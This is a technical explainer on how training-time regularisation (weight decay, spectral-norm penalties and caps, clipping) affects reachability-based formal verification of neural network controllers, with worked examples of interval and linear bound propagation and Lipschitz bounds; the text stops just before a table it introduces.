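# How regularisation during training affects the formal verification of neural network controllers

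## Neural controllers and reachability analysis

A neural controller is a neural network that takes the measured state of a physical system, such as the position and speed of a vehicle, and returns a control input, such as a steering angle or motor force. Engineers train these networks by reinforcement learning or by imitating an existing controller, then test them in simulation. Each simulation covers only one starting state. Formal verification aims to prove that the system meets a requirement from all of the infinitely many starting states in a given set. A common method is reachability analysis, in which a program computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach and checks that set against the requirement.

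Two controllers can steer a system in much the same way and still differ greatly in how hard they are to verify, because the size of the computed reachable set depends on the individual weights as well as on the function they jointly represent. Regularisation, which means any penalty or constraint in training beyond the task objective, affects which weights training produces.

### The closed loop

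Control engineers call the system under control the plant and describe it by a differential equation x′ = f(x, u), where x is the state and u the control input. The controller is a function κ from states to control inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a feed-forward network as a sequence of layers, each of which multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function. Two common activation functions are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.

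The plant and controller form a closed loop. At regular intervals, called control steps, the controller reads the state x and computes the input u = κ(x), which stays constant until the next reading. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) formalises this system with a plant equation, a controller, a control step and a set of initial states. It also requires the plant dynamics f to be Lipschitz continuous in x, so that the output of f changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in x. This ensures that each initial state leads to exactly one trajectory.

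One of their test systems is small enough to follow by hand:

x₁′ = x₂,  x₂′ = u·x₂² − x₁

The control step is 0.2 seconds. The loop starts anywhere in the square [0.8, 0.9] × [0.5, 0.6], and after 35 steps it should be inside the target [0, 0.2] × [0.05, 0.3]. With u = 0 the equations describe a frictionless oscillator, whose state circles the origin at a constant distance. The initial states are between 0.94 and 1.08 from the origin and the target states are at most about 0.36 from it, so the controller has to remove energy. Half the squared distance changes at the rate u·x₂³, so u slows the motion when its sign is opposite to that of x₂ and has almost no effect when x₂ is near zero.

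A requirement of this kind is called a reach-avoid property, whether or not there are regions to avoid along the way. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) require the set of states at the final step to lie inside the goal, and the set at each step not to overlap the forbidden region for that step. The small system has a goal but no forbidden region.

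### One step, repeated

The reachable set at a given time is the set of all states the closed loop can then be in. Reachability analysis computes an enclosure of it, a set certain to contain it, also known as an over-approximation. One pass of the procedure in Huang and colleagues goes like this:

1. Compute a set U that contains κ(x) for every x in the current set.
2. Compute a set that contains every solution of the plant equation over the next 0.2 seconds, for every start in the current set and every u in U.
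3. Take the end of that tube of solutions as the new current set, and go back to the beginning.

For the small system, the program makes 35 passes and then checks whether the last set lies inside the target. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) still follows this pattern, alternating between bounding the controller and propagating the plant, although newer tools can also bound the two together as a single function.

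The procedure is sound: whatever it proves about the enclosure holds for the real loop. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, give the argument in one line. Write Φ for one step of the loop, R for the true reachable set and E for the enclosure. If E contains R at step k, then

E(k+1) ⊇ Φ(E(k)) ⊇ Φ(R(k)) = R(k+1),

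since a larger set of inputs cannot have a smaller set of outputs. The two sets are equal at the start, so the enclosure contains the reachable set at every later step.

Soundness guarantees only that a "safe" verdict is correct. If the last enclosure sticks out of the target, some trajectory may miss the target, or every trajectory may arrive and only the enclosure's excess sticks out. The program then returns "unknown", which Xie and Alanwar point out carries no information about safety. A verdict of "unsafe" requires a concrete starting state whose trajectory breaks the requirement. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents to control engineers the verifier α,β-CROWN, which therefore runs a separate search for counterexamples and returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". A controller that is hard to verify usually gets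 "unknown", whatever its actual behaviour.

### Intervals, zonotopes, Taylor models and linear bounds

Much of the excess in an enclosure comes from lost dependencies between quantities. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example replaces the network with the linear rule u = 2x₂ − 2. As x₂ ranges over its initial values from 0.5 to 0.6, the true values of the term u·x₂² in the small plant range from −0.288 to −0.25, a width of 0.038.

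Interval analysis gives each quantity a lower and an upper bound, and combines these bounds without tracking how the quantities depend on each other. Here u lies in [−1, −0.8] and x₂² in [0.25, 0.36], so the computed interval for their product is [−0.36, −0.2], which is more than four times as wide as the true range. The lower bound comes from multiplying u = −1, which occurs only at x₂ = 0.5, by x₂² = 0.36, which occurs only at x₂ = 0.6. For this reason, Everett and colleagues object to methods that first bound the control and then apply both extremes at every state.

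A zonotope is a set with a centre and a list of generator directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Two variables can share a factor, as x₂ = 0.55 + 0.05a and u = −0.9 + 0.1a share a. The product x₂²u is then −0.27225 − 0.01925a plus small terms in a² and a³. An ordinary zonotope keeps the linear dependence on a but has to bound the small terms as a new, unrelated error, which gives a width of about 0.042. Polynomial zonotopes, which Xie and Alanwar use, also keep the higher powers.

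A Taylor model instead encloses a function with a polynomial and an interval remainder. For the toy controller, the polynomial 2x₂³ − 2x₂² is exact and the remainder is zero. For a real network, the polynomial only approximates the controller, and the remainder covers the difference. The model preserves dependencies as far as the polynomial expresses them, but the polynomial needs many terms as the degree or the number of variables grows.

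α,β-CROWN uses linear bound propagation, which computes two linear functions of the network's input, one that stays below the output over the whole current set and one that stays above. As Li and colleagues explain, the calculation starts at the output and works back layer by layer, substituting as it goes. It handles weight matrices exactly, along with any ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the current set. If the input can be either negative or positive, the ReLU is unstable, and the method bounds it with two straight lines. The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of its input range, and the lower line runs through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The resulting bounds keep linear dependencies on the input, which plain intervals lose, and computing them takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training.

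Over many steps, the way the controller's output is approximated greatly affects how tight the computed sets are. Huang and colleagues controlled the small system with a network that had two hidden layers of twenty neurons and a mixture of ReLU and tanh activations. They analysed it twice with the same controller, so the true reachable set was the same in both runs. When they replaced the controller's output with an interval at each step, the computed sets blew up within 25 steps. With a polynomial and an error bound instead, the sets stayed tight and the program proved that the loop reaches the target.

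### Why nobody computes the exact set

The basic question for a single pass through a ReLU network is whether any input in a given region produces an output in another given region. Katz and colleagues gave a proof that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired flaws in that proof and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

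Those results concern the worst case over networks with any number of inputs, but controllers often have few. Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, proved that for networks with one hidden layer, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed, though it remains exponential in the number of inputs. With two inputs, each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane. Twenty lines cut the plane into at most 211 pieces, on each of which the network is linear. This is far fewer than the million or so on-off patterns that 20 neurons could otherwise form, so exact analysis of one pass through such a controller is quite feasible. It is much harder over all 35 steps, because the pieces can multiply at each step and a nonlinear plant bends their edges.

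No algorithm can decide reachability for every neural-network control system if the number of steps is unlimited. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann built a ReLU network with three inputs and three outputs that carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a minimal model of a computer. Their plant just returns the control input as the next state, so running the control loop executes the machine's program. A general method for deciding reachability would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. If the number of steps is fixed and the plant is this simple, one can unroll the loop into a single long network, which makes reachability decidable, though still hard.

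### Over-approximation error and tractability

The exact reachable set cannot be computed, so verification incurs an over-approximation error, the excess of the enclosure over the true set. Researchers can only estimate this error, either by comparing the enclosure with simulated trajectories, which lie inside the true set, or by comparing the volumes of two enclosures of the same system.

The error compounds because a larger current set makes more ReLUs unstable and remainders wider, which makes the next set larger still. The plant also adds error, through what Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe as the well-known wrapping effect. In the small system with u = 0, each step rotates the initial square by 0.2 radians. A program that draws a new upright box around the rotated one widens it by a factor of about 1.18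 each time. After 35 steps the box is over 30 units across, more than 300 times too wide, while the true set is still a square with sides of 0.1. This calculation doesn't involve a network, so penalising a network's weights would not fix the error, but a better set representation would.

Tractability is how far verification gets with given resources. Researchers measure it by the run time, the number of steps before the enclosure blows up, the share of benchmark properties that a tool decides within a time limit, or the largest perturbation or initial set for which the proof still succeeds, which Xie and Alanwar find by bisection.

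These measures can give conflicting results. In *Towards Verification-Aware Knowledge Distillation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*, Fan, Huang and colleagues ran the tool Verisig on three tanh controllers for the same small system. The controllers differed in their Lipschitz bound, a computed upper limit on how much the output can change relative to a change in the input.

| Lipschitz bound | Step at which the analysis failed | Run time |
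|---|---|---|
| 11.3 | 22 | 11.5 s |
| 100 | 14 | 11.2 s |
| 400 | 5 | 3.0 s |

The last controller was the hardest to verify, and its run time was the shortest only because the program failed early. Run time also depends as much on the tool as on the controller. In tests by Huang and colleagues, two tools took 3,184 and 41 seconds to prove the same property of the same ReLU controller.

The share of properties decided has a different weakness, because a program can tighten its bounds by running longer. α,β-CROWN splits the input set into smaller sets and bounds each separately, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. A controller with loose bounds may therefore still pass after more computation, and a longer time limit can hide a difference between two controllers. How much the bounds tighten in a given time depends on the method. Everett and colleagues replaced a slow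 relaxation with a faster, looser one, used part of the saved time for splitting, and got one-fifth of the excess in 1/150 of the computing time. A successful proof also does not imply a tight enclosure, since a loose one is enough if the target is large.

The difficulty remains despite better methods. Tool developers compare their programs on neural-network control systems every year, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent competition. Yet Manganaris and colleagues find that this family of methods has succeeded mostly on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. This limited success is a good reason to examine the controller as well as the verification tool.

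### Regularisation

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to minimise a task loss, for instance the average difference from a reference controller. Regularisation changes the objective to

J(θ) = J_task(θ) + λ·R(θ),

where R is a penalty and the number λ sets how much task loss a given reduction in R is worth. The most familiar penalty is the sum of squared weights, which practitioners use against overfitting. For verification, R should be something that makes enclosures grow. One candidate is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region. Other methods penalise unstable ReLUs, or the size of the computed set itself. A hard limit, such as a cap on the norm of each weight matrix, serves the same purpose without a λ.

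There is some reason to think this is possible, because a controller only has to be right in the states that the closed loop reaches, feedback corrects many small deviations, and very different weights can represent nearly the same function. Fan and colleagues trained all three controllers in the table to imitate the same optimal controller, and their Lipschitz bounds still differed by a factor of 35.

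The room for improvement may also be smaller than that factor suggests. Some tasks need a controller that reacts sharply, and a penalty that makes the controller sluggish could leave the small oscillator with too much energy to reach its target. The enclosure might then be tight even though the property is false. So the comparison has to hold control performance roughly fixed, measured by reward, cost, tracking error or distance from a reference controller, and test whether training can still pick a controller that is easier to verify.

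## How weights turn into over-approximation error

Interval analysis is the easiest method to follow by hand, and it shows how weights enlarge an enclosure. At each layer, it encloses the possible values in a box with centre c and radius r_j in each coordinate j. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule for a linear layer Wx + b. The new centre is Wc + b and the new radii are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU and tanh have slopes between 0 and 1, so they cannot widen an interval, and all the growth inside the network comes from the weight matrices.

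### Boxes through the layers

For a single linear layer, the new box is the smallest one that contains all the outputs, because each output reaches its limits at corners of the input box. Over-approximation begins at the second layer. Take two inputs that each range over [−r, r], and two hidden neurons that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Each neuron ranges over [−2r, 2r]. If the output is half their sum, it equals x₁ and stays within [−r, r], but interval analysis returns [−2r, 2r]. It gets the upper bound by combining x₁ + x₂ = 2r, which occurs only at the corner (r, r), with x₁ − x₂ = 2r, which occurs only at (r, −r).

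With n linear layers in a row, the smallest box has radii |Wₙ⋯W₁|r, while the computed box has radii |Wₙ|⋯|W₁|r. The computed box can be larger because its formula takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, so terms of opposite sign cannot cancel as they can in the first formula. Both formulas also hold for a ReLU network if every ReLU stays active.

Over-approximation error can prevent a verifier from proving a property that holds. In a small classifier that Mao and colleagues work through, the property holds if the difference between two outputs is always below zero. The difference never exceeds −0.3, but interval analysis gives an upper bound of 0.6, so it cannot prove the property.

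They define the tightness of a network as the radius of the smallest box divided by the radius of the computed one, and derive its typical value for the random weights a network has before training. With two linear layers and 20 hidden neurons, their formula gives about 0.28, so the computed box is about 3.6 times too wide. With 500 hidden neurons it gives 0.056, or 18 times too wide. Tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the width and falls exponentially with depth. For four layers of width 20, it is at most 0.077.

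Tightness does not depend on the overall size of the weights. Multiplying every matrix in a three-layer linear network by 0.9 multiplies the widths of both the exact and the computed output boxes by about 0.73. The excess width shrinks, which helps if the computed box has to fit inside a fixed target, but the box is still too wide by the same factor. To change that factor, training has to change the pattern of the weights, not just their size. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that image classifiers can be trained to have tight interval bounds, although these bounds can be very weak for ordinary networks.

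The same thing happens outside neural networks, because interval bounds depend on how a function is written. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses the example of (x₁ + x₂)² over the square [−1, 1]². Interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [0, 4], for this form, but gives [−2, 4] for the expanded form, x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + x₂². Similarly, many different sets of weights can represent the same controller.

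### Row sums and spectral norms

If all the input radii are equal, the largest radius of the new box is the old radius times the largest row sum of |W|, so this row-sum norm is the right measure of a weight matrix for interval analysis. Many training methods instead limit the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which W can scale a vector's Euclidean length. For an n × n matrix, the two norms can differ by a factor of up to √n in either direction.

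A Hadamard matrix of order 20 shows how large the difference can get. All its entries are 1 or −1 and its rows are orthogonal. Divided by √20, it preserves Euclidean length, so its spectral norm is 1. But the absolute values in each row sum to 20/√20 = √20 ≈ 4.47, so interval analysis widens every side of the box by that factor. Three such layers widen the computed box by a factor of 20^1.5 ≈ 89, the maximum for three 20-wide layers of spectral norm 1. If the second matrix is the transpose of the first and the third is the same as the first, the first two cancel out, and the smallest box containing the true outputs is only 4.47 times as wide as the input box. The computed box is therefore 20 times as wide as necessary.

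The spectral norm can also overestimate how much a matrix widens a box. A 20 × 20 matrix with ones in its first column and zeros elsewhere has a spectral norm of √20, but its row sums are all 1, so it does not widen a box.

Controllers usually have few inputs and outputs, which limits how much interval analysis widens the box. The controller for the small oscillator has two inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output. If every layer has a spectral norm of 1, interval analysis can widen the box by a factor of up to 8.9, while the true output moves by at most √2 ≈ 1.4 times the input radius. A cap on the spectral norms therefore limits the controller's real behaviour much more tightly than its interval bounds.

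Lipschitz constants fit into the same picture. Jafarpour and colleagues prove that the smallest interval around a function's outputs is at most as wide as the input interval times the function's Lipschitz constant, if one measures each change by its largest coordinate. The computed interval, in turn, cannot be wider than the input interval times the product of the layers' row-sum norms, which is a Lipschitz bound. In terms of the widest coordinate:

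true range ≤ computed interval ≤ product of row-sum norms × input width.

Interval analysis is therefore never looser than this particular Lipschitz bound. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning-Based Verification of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Policies* that it is usually tighter, and they use intervals in their verifier wherever the proof allows.

Verifiers that don't use boxes need other norms. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Efficient Norm-Based Reachable Sets via Iterative Dynamic Programming*, enclose the states in a set ‖S(x − c)‖ ≤ y, where c is the centre, y the size and S a matrix that fixes the shape. With the largest-coordinate norm, the set is a box, possibly slanted, and its growth depends on row sums of the matrices that bound the system's derivative. With the Euclidean norm, the set is an ellipsoid and its growth depends on eigenvalues.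 For a linear system, a shape matrix that follows the dynamics over time gives the exact reachable set. For nonlinear systems, no such matrix exists in general, but optimising how S changes over time still shrinks the final enclosure. Limiting spectral norms should therefore help verifiers that use ellipsoids more than those that use boxes.

The choice of norm also affects the Lipschitz bound. For example, suppose one linear layer multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the next adds 0.1 times the first result to 10 times the second. Together they compute x₁ + x₂. Badings and colleagues measure changes by the sum of the absolute coordinates, for which the matrix norm is the largest column sum. That is 10 in each layer, so the usual product gives a bound of 100, although the true constant is 1. They therefore give each neuron its own weight in the norm, and compute the best weights in one pass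 from the output back to the input. The improved bound here is exactly 1. On their trained networks, the method took 0.2 seconds. LipBaB, an algorithm that repeatedly improves its bound, started with one that was on average 20% larger and took at least 27 seconds to find a better one.

### Error at the activation functions

In linear bound propagation, errors within the network arise only at the activation functions. For an unstable ReLU whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the formulas in Li and colleagues imply that the upper of the two bounding lines, at an input of zero, has a height of

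−lu/(u − l).

The lower line is at zero there, so if the two lines are parallel, this is the gap between them everywhere. The gap is 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] and 0.05 for [−0.1, 0.1]. Multiplying both ends of the range by a number multiplies the gap by the same number, so the error grows linearly. The gap also depends on where the range lies. The range [−0.1, 1.9] is as wide as [−1, 1] but has a gap of only 0.095.

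A neuron's incoming weights affect the error by setting its range, and its outgoing weight multiplies the resulting gap. For example, if a neuron has incoming weights 3 and −2, both inputs have a radius of 0.1, and the neuron's range is centred on zero, then the range is [−0.5, 0.5] and the gap is 0.25. An outgoing weight of 2 turns this gap into an uncertainty of 0.5 in the control input. Halving all three weights reduces the uncertainty to 0.125, a quarter of the original. With one hidden layer, the total error is at most the sum of these contributions over all unstable ReLUs, so their number also matters.

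For tanh and other smooth functions, a program can replace the function with its tangent at the centre of the range and bound the error with Taylor's theorem. The error is at most half the largest second derivative times ρ², where ρ is the radius of the range. This bound is 0.385ρ² for tanh and 0.048ρ² for the sigmoid, a similar curve between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.1, the tanh error is at most 0.004 in either direction, compared with a gap of 0.05 for a ReLU over the same range. Halving the incoming weights halves ρ, which cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound is too loose to be useful for wide ranges. At ρ = 3 it is 3.5, although tanh only takes values between −1 and 1.

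Jafarpour and colleagues describe a similar contrast for functions in general. As the input box shrinks, the over-approximation error of plain interval evaluation falls in proportion to the box's width, while the error of methods that use bounds on the derivative falls with the square of the width. But these rates are a poor guide to the error on any particular box. With both inputs in [−0.1, 0.1], plain interval evaluation of (x₁ + x₂)² gives the exact range, [0, 0.04], while a derivative-based method centred on the midpoint gives [−0.08, 0.08].

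A ReLU has no derivative at its kink, so if the kink stays in the middle of the range, the gap remains a quarter of the range's width however small the box becomes. Splitting the box still helps because the neuron is stable on the many pieces that miss the kink. Jafarpour and colleagues put the computation for a single pass at the order of k²M³ for k layers of M neurons, whatever the weights are. Larger weights therefore don't slow a pass, but they lead to a wider enclosure or more splitting.

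The plant can enlarge the controller's error further. Li and colleagues bound the product of two variables between planes, and the band between the best planes is at most half the product of the variables' widths. In the small oscillator, the control input u multiplies x₂². If u and x₂² have widths of 0.2 and 0.11, the band is at most 0.011 wide. Doubling the controller's gain doubles the width of u and therefore this bound, even though the plant is unchanged.

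### Sampling and the Lipschitz bound

In ReachNN, the tool that Huang and colleagues built, large weights can increase the running time directly. The tool approximates the controller κ over the current box by a Bernstein polynomial P, which is a weighted average of κ's values at regularly spaced points. The method requires only that κ has a Lipschitz constant, so it works for any mixture of the common activation functions. For m inputs, with input j ranging from l_j to u_j and the polynomial having degree d_j in that input, the error is at most

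(L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/d_m) · max_j (u_j − l_j),

where L is a Lipschitz bound for κ. With two inputs, a box width of 0.2, degree 3 in each input and L = 10, this comes to 0.82. Getting it down to 0.01 would take a polynomial of degree 20,000 in each input.

Huang and colleagues therefore use this formula mainly as a theoretical guide and estimate the error by sampling. They cut the box into a grid with p_j cells along side j, and compare P with κ at the centre of each cell. Between the centre of a cell and its corners, neither function can change by more than L times half the diagonal. The error over the whole box is then at most L times the diagonal of a cell, plus the largest difference at any centre. To keep the first term below a chosen precision δ, they set

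p_j = L(u_j − l_j)√m / δ, rounded up.

For m = 2 inputs, a box width of 0.2 and δ = 0.01, a Lipschitz bound of L = 10 gives 283 cells along each side, or about 80,000 samples. A bound of 100 gives 2,829 cells along each side, or about 8 million samples. The number of samples grows with L to the power m, and the program needs a new grid at every control step.

The number of samples required soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Huang and colleagues also studied two controllers for a pendulum on a cart, which has four state variables. The controllers had Lipschitz bounds of 874.5 and 14.7, and the initial box was 0.05 wide in each direction. At δ = 0.01, the rule gives about 6 × 10¹⁵ samples for the first controller and 467 million for the second. Verifying the first controller this way requires a much larger δ, so its large Lipschitz bound results in a looser enclosure rather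 than a longer computation.

The tool calculates L by multiplying one factor per layer. Each factor is the norm of the weight matrix times the steepest slope that the activation function can have over its current range. This slope is at most 1 for ReLU and tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Overestimates in the factors also multiply, so if each of three factors is twice as large as it should be, L is eight times too large, and a grid for two inputs needs 64 times as many samples.

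The polynomial's measured fitting error is only a small part of the error bound. Huang and colleagues compared the polynomial P with three controllers at many points of a box 0.2 wide. The differences were on the order of 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks and 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network, while the error bounds that ReachNN used on the same benchmark were about 0.02 for the first two and 0.009 for the ReLU network. Huang and colleagues call their error estimate quite conservative, and name the large number of samples as the main reason ReachNN was slower than its competitors.

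Badings and colleagues use a grid for a different kind of proof, which covers systems with random disturbances. They train a second network V, whose value has to fall on average at every step until the system reaches its target. Such a V guarantees a minimum probability of reaching the target without entering an unsafe region. The program checks the condition at grid points and requires a safety margin of τK, where τ is the mesh size and

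K = L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1).

The three constants are Lipschitz bounds for V, the plant and the controller. Halving K allows twice the mesh spacing for the same margin, which means an eighth as many points when there are three state variables. The formula includes the 1 because the current state affects the next one directly as well as through the controller. Reducing the controller's bound from 10 to 5 cuts K by 45%, but reducing it from 1 to 0.5 cuts K by only 25%. A constant controller, with a bound of zero, still leaves K at L_V · L_f.

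### Repetition in closed loop

A similar limit appears when a program repeats its calculation. For example, in the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u, where x⁺ is the next state, x grows by 20% per step without control. With the controller u = −kx, the loop as a whole is x⁺ = (1.2 − k)x, so the true width of an interval of states changes by a factor of |1.2 − k| per step.

Interval analysis bounds the two terms separately. If the current interval has width w, then 1.2x has width 1.2w, u has width kw, and their sum has width (1.2 + k)w. An interval with a starting width of 0.1 grows as follows:

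| Step | True, k = 0.7 | Computed, k = 0.7 | True, k = 0.3 | Computed, k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.190 | 0.090 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.361 | 0.081 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.013 | 0.686 | 0.073 | 0.338 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 1.303 | 0.066 | 0.506 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 2.476 | 0.059 | 0.759 |

After five steps, the computed interval is about 790 times too wide for k = 0.7, the better controller, and 13 times too wide for k = 0.3. Jafarpour and colleagues explain that a method that passes only the controller's output range to the plant in effect treats the controller as an adversary. A stronger controller could do more harm if its output were unrelated to the state.

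Smaller weights slow the growth of the computed interval. Its width passes 10 at step 8 for k = 0.7, at step 12 for k = 0.3, and at step 26 with no control. But the growth factor 1.2 + k is at least 1.2 for any k ≥ 0, so this analysis can never show that the interval shrinks. Smaller weights also make the real loop contract more slowly. The true width falls to a tenth of its initial value in 4 steps with k = 0.7 and in 22 steps with k = 0.3. At k = 0.2 or below, the loop does not contract at all.

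The interaction-aware method of Jafarpour and colleagues removes the limit by combining controller and plant in a better way. It takes linear bounds on the network from a verifier such as CROWN and inserts them into the plant's equations before computing intervals. For a linear plant with state matrix A and input matrix B, and a controller close to Cx, the method works with the sum A + BC, in which terms of opposite sign can cancel. In the scalar example this sum is 1.2 − k. The method scales to a platoon of vehicles with 200 state variables.

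The error from the activation functions remains. Suppose the bounds on the network form a band around −kx of width 0.2w, as can happen with a ReLU whose kink lies inside the interval. For k = 0.7, the computed width is then multiplied by 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 at each step and is 0.017 after five steps. For k = 0.3, the factor is 1.1 and the width grows to 0.161. This comparison slightly favours k = 0.7, because a network with a smaller gain would probably have a narrower band. If the band shrinks in proportion to k, the factor for k = 0.3 is about 0.99 and the final width is 0.093, still more than five times the width for k = 0.7. So the stronger controller has the tighter enclosure with this method, the reverse of the result with plain intervals.

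### Sensitivity, Lipschitz bound and enclosure

A controller's true sensitivity, its Lipschitz bound and the width of its enclosure can vary largely independently. Lipschitz continuity measures worst-case sensitivity (Luo, 2025, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*), which depends only on the function the network computes. The Lipschitz bound also depends on the weights that represent the function, and the enclosure depends on the weights, the verification method and the plant. The table compares three linear networks, two of them from the examples above. Each number is the width of the output interval divided by the width of the input interval.

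| Network | True factor | Interval analysis | Product of row-sum norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50x | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10x₁ and 0.1x₂, then 0.1 times the first plus 10 times the second | 2 | 2 | 101 |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then half their sum | 1 | 2 | 2 |

For the first network, the Lipschitz bound and the output interval are both exact, so the interval is wide only because the controller is sensitive. Narrowing it requires training a less sensitive controller.

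The second network has exact intervals, but its Lipschitz bound is about 50 times too high. Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number can lower the bound to 2 without changing any output. The same rescaling works for ReLU networks if it includes the biases. ReachNN would then need far fewer samples, but interval analysis and linear bound propagation would return the same enclosure as before.

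In the third network, the product of the spectral norms is √2 × 1/√2 = 1, which equals the true Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. The interval is still twice as wide as it should be. The product can never be lower than the true constant, so penalising it could not narrow the interval without changing the function.

The different Lipschitz bounds of Fan and colleagues' three controllers are therefore hard to interpret. Much of the difference may be looseness in the bound, but we cannot tell from the bounds alone. A large bound cannot itself have made the analysis fail earlier, because Verisig does not use it. Verisig replaces each neuron with a differential equation, as Huang and colleagues describe. A more likely cause is that larger weights widened the input ranges of the tanh neurons, whose approximation error grows with the square of the range.

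## Limiting weight norms and Lipschitz constants during training

Training can keep weights small with a penalty or a constraint. A penalty encourages smaller norms, but their final size depends on the penalty coefficient λ and the task, so it is unknown until training ends. A constraint sets an upper limit in advance, and every network that training can produce satisfies it. In both cases, multiplying the norms of the trained layers gives a valid Lipschitz bound, so proofs about a network trained with a penalty are just as sound. However, a penalty does not guarantee in advance that the bound will be small enough to be useful.

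### Penalties

Plain gradient descent updates a weight matrix W by W ← W − ηG, where G is the gradient of the task loss and η is the step size. An L2 penalty adds λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the objective, and the update becomes

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηG.

L2 regularisation penalises the sum of squared weights. It is also called weight decay because the penalty shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each training step. The sum of squared weights in a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches a particular set of perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so weight decay reduces it, but weight decay also shrinks the smaller singular values, which do not affect the norm.

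Weight decay can tighten the Lipschitz bound of a network with badly scaled layers without changing the function it computes. Take the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with incoming weights of 10 and 0.1 and outgoing weights of 0.1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of about 10, so the Lipschitz bound is about 100, although the true constant is √2. The squared weights add up to about 200. With all four weights set to 1, the function is the same, but the squared weights add up to 4 and the bound is √2. Weight decay therefore favours the second version. Like any such rescaling, this helps ReachNN but does not tighten interval enclosures.

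The spectral-norm penalty acts on the largest singular value alone. In the version by Yoshida and Miyato, which Luo reviews, the objective gains λ/2 times the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms. Let v be the unit vector that W stretches most, σ the factor and u the direction of the result, so that Wv = σu. The update is then

W ← W − η(G + λσuvᵀ).

The program estimates σ, u and v by power iteration, which multiplies a vector alternately by W and its transpose and rescales it to length 1 after each multiplication. This takes little enough computation to run at every training step. The estimate of σ can be too low but never too high, so a proof needs a more careful calculation after training.

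Huang and colleagues penalise the product of the spectral norms, which is the Lipschitz bound. In each layer's update, the product of the other layers' norms replaces the factor σ in front of uvᵀ. Suppose three layers have norms of 10, 2 and 1. The sum-of-squares penalty acts on them with strengths of 10λ, 2λ and λ, and the product penalty with strengths of 2λ, 10λ and 20λ. The product penalty is therefore strongest on the layer with the smallest norm. It also weakens quickly as training proceeds. At a bound of 874.5 spread evenly over five layers, its strength is 226λ per layer, but at a bound of 14.7 spread evenly over three layers it is only 6λ. Huang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the gradient involves only the direction the matrix stretches most. The matrix shrinks little in the other directions, which may hold information that the controller needs.

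A gradient penalty acts on the network's function instead of its weights. The program samples inputs, computes the network's slope at each one and penalises steep slopes. Luo describes a version from image generation that pulls the slope towards 1, but penalising only slopes above a limit would make more sense for a controller. The penalty measures the real slope, so loose bounds do not distort it. But it has no direct effect on the slope between the sampled inputs, and the verifier still has to compute a bound from the weights.

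### Constraints

A program can enforce a cap c on the spectral norm of a weight matrix W by projection. After each gradient step, it computes the singular values of W and replaces any that exceed c with c, which gives the nearest matrix that respects the cap. Multiplying the whole matrix by c/σ whenever its spectral norm σ exceeds c takes less computation. If L layers each have a cap of c, the Lipschitz bound is at most c to the power L. For a bound of 14.7 with four weight matrices, c would be about 1.96. For a verifier based on intervals, capping the row-sum norm makes more sense, for example by scaling down each row whose absolute values sum to more than c.

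Weight clipping is a cruder projection that limits each individual weight to the range from −c to c. In a 20 × 20 matrix, this caps both the spectral norm and the row-sum norm at 20c. With c = 0.01, an example Luo takes from early work on image generators, three such layers would pass on at most 0.8% of any change in the input, so a controller built from them would hardly react to the state. Luo also notes that a very small c can make gradients vanish and reduce what the network can represent.

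Spectral normalisation stores an unrestricted matrix V, but the network uses W = V/σ(V), where σ(V) is the spectral norm of V. The optimiser updates V using gradients that account for the division. If σ(V) is exact, the spectral norm of W is always 1, so the method enlarges small matrices as well as shrinking large ones. If σ(V) is estimated by power iteration, the true norm of W can be slightly above 1.

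The table shows one step of each method for a matrix that stretches one direction by 3 and a perpendicular direction by 1. The task gradient is set to zero and ηλ to 0.1.

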